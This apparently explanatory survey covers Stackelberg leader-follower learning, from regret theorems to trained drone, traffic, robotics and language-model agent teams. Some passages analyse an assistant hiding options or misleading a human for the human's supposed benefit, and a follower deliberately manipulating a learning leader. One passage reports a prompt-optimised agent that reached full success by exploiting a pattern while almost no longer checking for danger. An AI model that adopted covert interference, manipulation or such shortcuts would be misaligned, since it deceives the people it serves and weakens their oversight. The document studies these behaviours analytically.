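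The assistant may also want to learn the human's preferences. Suppose the human has to choose between two computers that both suit ordinary processing, and the assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics processors. If the assistant makes one of the first two look like a graphics machine, the human's choice shows which kind the human prefers. The human could also show this without being misled if the choice served as a code, with the first computer meaning "graphics". But the human and the assistant would need to have agreed on the code, and the human would have to ignore which computer is better. If both can send messages freely, the assistant doesn't need to mislead the human.

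Human error provides another reason. In a third example, one of two command options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary tells the human which option is better, and the full manual also says by how much. For a human who follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$:

| What the human reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
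| Summary (better option worth 4 on average) | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, if the better option is worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, if the better option is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, average of the two cases | 87% | 3.86 |

The assistant should provide the summary. But this conclusion relies on the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the human made errors equally often whatever the stakes, the manual would do no harm.

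Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one quality that only the human could see and another that the assistant might see. Hiding products helped when the assistant had private information, and the best number to hide rose with the amount of that information. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the reward.

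The assistant interferes in all these cases for the human's benefit, because the two share a reward. But someone who discovers a missing entry can't tell from that alone whether the assistant was helping. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose any interference and let users override it.

### When the follower wants something else

A follower with different interests can use the same foresight against the leader. Yu and Chen give this example, with the leader's reward first:

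| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Action 2** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

A myopic follower answers both actions with reply 1. The leader learns that action 1 earns 0.3 and action 2 earns 0.2, so it settles on action 1 and the follower gets 0.1. A follower that plans ahead answers action 1 with reply 2 instead. This lowers the follower's reward by 0.05 each time, but action 1 now earns the leader only 0.1, so the leader moves to action 2. The follower then earns 1 in almost every round.

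The leader earns 0.1 less in every round, indefinitely, than it would at the Stackelberg equilibrium, so its regret grows linearly. Action 2 is the better choice against these replies, so the leader's learning algorithm hasn't failed in the usual sense. More accurate estimates of the rewards it receives would lead it to the same choice.

Yu and Chen's algorithm finds the best such strategy for a follower that knows both reward functions. It starts with the pair of actions that is best for the follower, and has the follower answer every other leader action with the reply that is worst for the leader. If the leader would then prefer its action in that pair, the strategy works. If not, the algorithm tries the follower's next-best pair.

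With a shared reward, the algorithm would stop at the team optimum, the pair that both agents like best. The follower's bad replies to other actions would then make the leader's mistakes easier to notice, as the worker did by using screws on the right. With separate rewards, the follower uses the same replies to steer the leader away from its best action.

The follower can also learn to manipulate the leader from noisy rewards if it sees both its own rewards and the leader's. Against a leader using Yu and Chen's UCB rule with the enlarged bonus, the follower departs from its best strategy in only about $AB\log(ABT/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap it has to detect. After enough rounds, the leader almost certainly takes the action the follower wants. In simulated games with five actions each and random rewards, manipulation raised the follower's average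 reward by about 0.22 when it knew the reward functions and about 0.3 when it had to learn them. If the follower sees only its own rewards, Yu and Chen argue that it can't plan a manipulation and should best-respond.

### When both agents plan ahead

The leader in that example is easy to exploit because it doesn't consider why the follower replies as it does. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) ask in *Is Knowledge Power?* whether an uninformed agent could protect itself by choosing a better learning algorithm. In their model, two players choose algorithms for a long repeated game with simultaneous moves, and each algorithm must be a best response to the other. One player knows the rewards, and the other has at most an unreliable hint about them. The benchmark for each player is its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn as a leader who knew the game and faced a best-responding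 follower.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the informed player can always reach its benchmark in some equilibrium. For the uninformed player, there are games in which no equilibrium reaches it, however long they play. In their simplest example, two games are equally likely and the uninformed player has no hint. The informed player's reward comes first:

| | Game 1: C | Game 1: D | Game 2: C | Game 2: D |
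|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The uninformed player chooses C or D. Its rewards are the same in both games, so they don't reveal which one it is playing. If it led and knew the game, it would choose C in game 1 and earn 1, and D in game 2 and earn 2, for an average of 1.5. But in game 2 the informed player earns only 0.1 if the other chooses D, compared with 1 if the other chooses C, so the informed player does better to always take A, as if they were playing game 1. The uninformed player can't safely choose D to test whether they really are, because it loses 32 if the informed player takes A.

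The uninformed player may still work out which game it is in. In some equilibria of other games, it does so but can't use this knowledge. If it would use the knowledge against the informed player's interests, the informed player has a reason to switch to an algorithm that doesn't reveal the game. A player that received increasingly accurate information from outside the game could reach its benchmark.

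When the players share a reward, both benchmarks equal the value of the team optimum, so the equilibrium in which the informed player reaches its benchmark gives the uninformed player the same reward. Poor equilibria may still exist, as they do at the bench when both agents choose at once, but the informed player no longer has a reason to conceal the game.

### How much damage limited manipulation can do

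A follower whose interests differ from the leader's may be able to manipulate the leader only a little. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) measures the effect in a game with quadratic costs. The leader announces how it will react to the follower's action and how it will estimate a number $\zeta$ that only the follower knows. It then sees the follower's actions with noise. In round $t$, the follower may depart from its myopic best response by $m_t$, but the expected total of $m_t^2$ can be at most $C_T$, up to a constant.

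In the worst case, the best regret the leader can guarantee is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}.$$

Without manipulation, the regret grows logarithmically. With a manipulation budget of $\sqrt T$, it grows as $\sqrt T$, and with a budget proportional to $T$, the leader may never learn to do well. The leader can achieve these rates without knowing the budget by averaging its past observations after removing the effect of its own estimates.

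No other way of estimating $\zeta$ can improve the rate, because a leader that is better at telling values of $\zeta$ apart is also easier to fool. If the leader could accurately distinguish two nearby values, a follower with one value could imitate a follower with the other. The leader would then learn the wrong value, which the imitating follower prefers. This argument holds even if the follower only approximately minimises its costs.

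The worker who taught the robot in 20 noiseless lessons also departed from the myopic best response, by 1 each time, so the sum of squared departures was 20. A sum of that size can add regret of order 20 in Güçlü and colleagues' game, but the worker's departures let the team avoid a search that would have lost millions of points.

Even a follower with different interests can help the leader by accident. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, the leader uses a poor rule that puts its estimate at 46% of the true value on average, while the follower wants the estimate to be three times the true value. A small manipulation budget raises the estimate to 48% and lowers the leader's average regret slightly, from 0.1461 to 0.1457 per round. With about 33 times that budget, the follower's manipulation directly harms the leader more than the better estimate helps, and the regret rises to 0.1546.

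## How trained multi-agent systems use the leader-follower order

The learners in the theorems keep a count for every action, or for every combination of state and joint action. They can't do this when an action is a steering angle or a paragraph of instructions, so larger systems use neural networks. The leader can still act before the follower in these systems, but almost none of the regret guarantees apply, and only experiments can show whether the order helps.

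### From simultaneous choices to a sequence

In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent usually has a neural network, its policy, that turns an observation into an action. If the agents act at the same moment, agent $i$ draws its action from $\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$, where $s$ is the state. To put the agents in order, the designer adds the earlier agents' actions to the input:

$$\pi^i(a^i\mid s,a^1,\dots,a^{i-1}).$$

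The agents compute their actions one after another, but this order exists only within the time step, and the environment still receives all the actions together. Training pushes each follower towards a better reply to the actions chosen before its own. Each leader treats the agents that choose after it as part of its environment.

*Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this approach developed. Early methods, such as the bi-level actor-critic of 2019, had only two levels, leader and follower. STEP, the 2023 method tested on the Penalty game, extended the sequence to any number of agents. A year later, STEER generated the sequence with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

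### Approximating the best response

To find a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has to know the follower's best response to each leader action. If the follower is a neural network, finding those responses would mean retraining it for every policy the leader considers. *CoNav-UAV* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) instead trains the two agents in turn, each against the latest version of the other. *TSC* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) gives the leaders' predicted actions to the follower's critic, a network that estimates future reward during training. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) fits a model of the follower's responses to data, then optimises the leader against that model.

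Alternating training can settle on a poor equilibrium, such as right and glue in the bench example. Once the robot always goes right, a worker who practises only on the parts it delivers never learns to use screws on the left. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method settles on mutual best responses, which in general differ from a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) alternates between a bandit algorithm that chooses instructions and the fine-tuning of several language models. It calls the fixed point a Stackelberg equilibrium, but its stated condition is only that neither side can improve given the other's behaviour. Right and glue would also meet that condition.

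### A high-altitude drone that dispatches a low-altitude one

In CoNav-UAV, two drones search a simulated city for targets that match a short description. The high-altitude drone leads. Its vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, picks out likely targets and sends the low-altitude drone to them one at a time. The follower's model turns camera images into flight movements.

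The leader sees the overhead image, the description, both drones' positions and the outcomes of earlier dispatches. The follower sees the view ahead, its own recent positions and the coordinates of its current target, but not the description. The drones also have separate rewards. The leader's reward is the fraction of true targets reached, minus penalties for mistakes such as false targets and collisions. The follower earns reward for approaching its current target, even if the leader picked the wrong building, and loses some for flying too close to obstacles.

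The leader's model stays frozen during training. After each episode, a model writes advice about what went well or badly, and the leader's later prompts include the most relevant and successful advice. At the end of each round, the follower retrains on the trips the leader ordered, learning to imitate a small expert controller that has access to the exact geometry of the city.

Song and colleagues compare the system with four single-drone methods and with AeroDuo, an earlier two-drone system whose agents train separately. Success is the share of targets that a drone comes within 20 metres of:

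| Distance to target | CoNav-UAV, best leader model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| 200 m | 35.7% | 9.3% |
| 300 m | 37.2% | 6.4% |

The results in the middle column are slightly inflated because they use the best of four leader models at each distance. In two new scenes, the system scored higher in five of six comparisons, by at most nine points.

The results after each stage of training say more about the relationship between the two agents. Averaged over all four leader models and three distances, success was:

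| Stage | Success |
|---|---|
| Before joint training | 19% |
| Leader learns | 22% |
| Follower retrains | 25% |
| Leader learns again | 21% |
| Follower retrains again | 29% |

The leader's second update made the team worse, apparently because it began ordering trips that the follower hadn't practised. Retraining the follower more than made up the loss. But retraining also gave the follower more data, and there was no comparison with a follower given the same amount of extra practice on random trips.

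The closest ablation, a test that removes part of a system, has the same problem because its last step combines adaptation with extra training. With the smallest leader model, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 17.4% when the leader used its advice on everything except dispatching. It reached 20.8% when the leader also used the dispatching advice and the follower had retrained, though the evidence for this last step is moderate (p = 0.06).

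Much of the performance depends little on the leader-follower game. With another leader model, removing a separate object detector lowered the success rate from 32.6% to 23.5%, and choosing advice at random lowered it to 26.9%. No ablation changes the order of moves, because the follower has no destination until the leader names one.

### Cars with local leaders

TSC controls cars that can't communicate with each other in dense traffic. Each car uses its own sensors to predict which neighbours' paths will weave through its own, and which car should yield. It selects the two most important of up to four neighbours and treats those it should yield to as its leaders. A car can therefore follow one neighbour while leading another, and the roles can change every twentieth of a second.

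Only the critic receives the leaders' predicted actions, not the policy that drives the car. All the cars act at once, so no follower sees its leader's move before choosing its own. The predictions come from the car's own observations and add no outside information, but they may still make the training signal fairer. If a leader merges recklessly, the critic can predict a poor outcome, which reduces the follower's penalty for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if prediction errors change a one-step value estimate by at most $\epsilon$, they change the long-run value by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.99.

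The cars only partly share a reward. The stated objective is the average of their individual rewards, but each car's update uses an estimate of its own future reward.

The main baselines are SigmaRL, in which the cars decide simultaneously, and XP-MARL, which adds a central controller to SigmaRL. The controller ranks the cars and tells the lower-ranked ones what the higher-ranked ones will do. A third baseline, MFPO, did slightly worse than SigmaRL. The table gives collision rates, roughly the percentage of time steps with a collision, and the last three columns are ablations of TSC:

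| Scenario | SigmaRL | XP-MARL | TSC | Critic without leaders | Random priorities | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloverleaf | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Weaving | 6.40 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| Merging | 4.28 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| Bypass | 5.06 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1.91 | 1.79 | 1.87 |

Zhang and colleagues trained every method for about a million steps, so longer training doesn't explain TSC's improvement over SigmaRL. Extra information doesn't explain it either, because considering all the neighbours made TSC worse. But the leader-follower part explains less of the improvement than the overall comparison suggests. Without leaders in the critic, TSC keeps between 64% and 98% of its improvement. Adding them removes most of the remaining collisions in three scenarios but makes almost no difference in weaving traffic. Each ablation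 removes only one part of TSC, so the other parts may partly compensate.

XP-MARL comes closer to testing the order itself, because it adds priorities to SigmaRL. It has 74% to 94% fewer collisions than SigmaRL. However, its lower-ranked cars are also told what the others are about to do, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction comes from the order and how much from that information.

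### Learning who should go first

Liu and colleagues let the agents' order change during the task. Their method, Hierarchical Priority Adjustment (HPA), controls two simulated bodies, a running "half-cheetah" and a two-legged walker. Two or three agents each control some of a body's joints, and they all share one reward. Each agent observes the state and the actions of the agents before it in the order. A higher-level policy sets the order and updates it every few steps, so which agent leads depends on the body's current posture.

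They argue that changing the order usually changes the equilibrium, and illustrate this with a game in which the agents have different payoffs. When the agents share a reward, changing the order can't change what the team achieves, because the equilibrium is the team optimum whichever agent leads.

Their proof relies on counting equations. The optimality conditions for $n$ agents under two different orders give $2n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, which normally have no common solution. But if the reward is shared and smooth, all its partial derivatives are zero at a maximum inside the range of possible actions, so all $2n$ equations hold there.

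The order can still affect learning, and it did. When Liu and colleagues trained STEP with each fixed order of three agents, one order reached a reward of only about 1,200 in a task where others did far better. HPA had the highest average reward in all four tasks:

| Task | HPA | HAPPO | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, two agents | 5,176 | 4,502 | 4,394 |
| Half-cheetah, three agents | 5,345 | 5,100 | 3,898 |
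| Walker, two agents | 4,532 | 3,461 | 2,845 |
| Walker, three agents | 4,232 | 3,785 | 3,451 |

HAPPO's agents beat STEP's, even though only STEP's agents see each other's current actions. The two methods differ in other ways, but seeing earlier actions doesn't guarantee a better result. HPA also beat two other simultaneous methods, MAPPO and HATRPO.

In the ablation, HPA did better than its own lower-level agents in the default order. With two agents, the upper policy used each order about half the time, even though one order did worse when fixed. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that different postures need different orders. But random switching would produce the same split, and they don't compare HPA with it. HPA starts with pretrained agents and gives them an extra reward derived from the upper policy's value estimates. Unless the baselines had equal pretraining, some of HPA's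 advantage may come from more training.

### Language models that hand work on

Teams of language models offer a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the order without training anything. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two coding agents separate requests for the same codebase. In the harder tasks, both requests require changes to the same code, and simply combining two separate solutions fails. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on those tasks:

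| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 2.74 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 |
| Alternating, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 |

In the hand-off, the second agent sees the files the first agent left but not the first agent's request. The first agent never sees the reply, so the information structure is close to hidden action. The hand-off more than triples success with almost no extra tokens, and further turns don't help. Agents working at the same time do about as well if they know each other's requests, but they use more than twice as many tokens. This suggests that the follower mainly needs information about the other agent's work, and that moving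 second provides it with few extra tokens.

Six combinations of software and open-weight models showed the same pattern, with average success rising from 19% to 60%. Reversing who went first lowered it to 46%, and showing the second agent the history of edits lowered it to 53%. Transcripts from Opus suggest that the history hurt because agents often took earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request and replaced them. Mediratta and colleagues also point out that taking turns becomes impractical with hundreds of agents, since each would have to wait for all the others.

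A model that delegates usually passes on much less information than a codebase contains. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), the main agent writes a brief, a subagent works in a separate context, and the main agent sees only the subagent's report. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured the effect of this kind of separation with four models from 2025. Each model either searched the web itself or had to send every question to a copy of itself that could search. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating agent 66%.

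When the leader lacked information, it often gave the worker a wrong instruction. Asked for the release year of a 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its worker to look up a song of the same name, and the worker correctly answered that the song was released in 2015. Information about failures also got lost between the worker and the leader. When a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when the leader had to delegate. Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report such failures, but this helped only a little.

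The leader may also know too little about its workers. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let eleven models delegate to one another. Models that were given only the others' names chose the best-suited worker in 14.2% of delegations. When they could look up the others' track records, that share rose to 29.5%, but overall task performance barely changed. One likely reason is that the models rarely delegated, between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task when they had only names. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would improve scores by 15 to 31 points, optimistically assuming that the best worker takes over the whole task and performs as well as it did on earlier ones.

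Even a leader with the right information can struggle to pass it on. In *PARLEY* (2026), GPT-4o guided a partner that couldn't see the map and succeeded in 55 of 100 conversations. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divided the information and controls for defusing a bomb among three agents, one that couldn't hear, one that couldn't speak and one that couldn't see. Teams built from seven newer models succeeded between 20% and 86% of the time, and about 60% of the losses came from communication.

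When delegation helps, extra computation may be the reason. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a team with a coordinator beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research benchmark, using about 15 times as many tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that single agents match or beat teams on questions that need several steps when both have the same reasoning budget. It attributes this to the information that can get lost whenever one agent summarises its work for another. Teams may still have an advantage on tasks that divide into independent parts. Kim and colleagues tested 180 configurations in 2025 and, according to *SPD-RAG* (2026), found that central coordination improved results on such tasks by 80.9%.

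Some researchers train the coordinator. *GVS5H* (2026) describes Conductor, a small model that learns by reinforcement how to connect its workers. In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025), a trained controller outperformed its best expert model when it had a large budget. If the workers don't learn, training such a leader is an ordinary learning problem. But the leader learns the best action for the workers as they are, which may not be the team optimum.

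Whether the agents share a reward depends on how the system scores them. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent can give up an amount $k$ of its own reward to find a danger that threatens only its partner. The agent receives a share $\alpha$ of the team's reward, and giving up $k$ is in its own interest only if $\alpha$ exceeds $0.35+k$. GPT-5.6 Sol never gave up $k$ when $\alpha$ was just below this threshold and always did when $\alpha$ was just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up $k$ in 46% of the cases where doing so lowered its total reward, and Fable 5 did in 98%.

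Malenfant also shows that agents can achieve a high team score without cooperating. Automatic prompt optimisation raised the success of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that checked for danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on the most attractive option always being the dangerous one. When Malenfant reversed that pattern, success fell to zero.

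### Where the theorems' assumptions fail

The theorem for hidden actions assumes a finite list of actions, a fixed order and a follower that learns at a known rate after every leader action. None of the trained systems meets all of these conditions:

| System | Reward | Actions | Follower | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNav-UAV | separate | target coordinates, flight movements | retrains on the leader's recent dispatches | fixed |
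| TSC | individual, averaged in the objective | speed and steering | learns with predicted leader actions | changes with traffic |
| HPA | shared | joint movements | learns, and sees earlier actions | chosen every few steps |
| Coding hand-off | joint test, separate requests | edits to code | does not learn | fixed |

Learning about each action separately quickly becomes impractical. Even with only one posture, a body that has six joints with ten settings each has a million joint actions. The chain of six agents had the same number, and its bound was ten billion rounds. Neural networks can learn faster because they generalise between similar actions, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

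The missing guarantee for the follower may matter more in practice. CoNav-UAV's leader scores each piece of advice by the rewards that followed it. If the follower carries out good advice badly at first, that advice can get a low score and rarely be tried again, just as the robot at the bench gives up on the left-hand fixture. Kao and colleagues' leader adds a bonus large enough to make up for the follower's past mistakes. CoNav-UAV gives recent episodes more weight and sometimes picks advice at random, which helps but provides no guarantee.

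When the order changes, an agent that sometimes leads and sometimes follows has to learn both roles, with less practice at each. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from six for three agents to 3.6 million for ten, which is why Liu and colleagues group the joints.

All the theorems assume that the follower either knows the team's reward or receives it after acting. This assumption fails when a language model delegates to a worker that sees only its brief, since that worker neither knows the reward nor receives it. The worker that looked up the song did exactly what its leader asked, and even a worker with a perfect record on such briefs would have made the same mistake.
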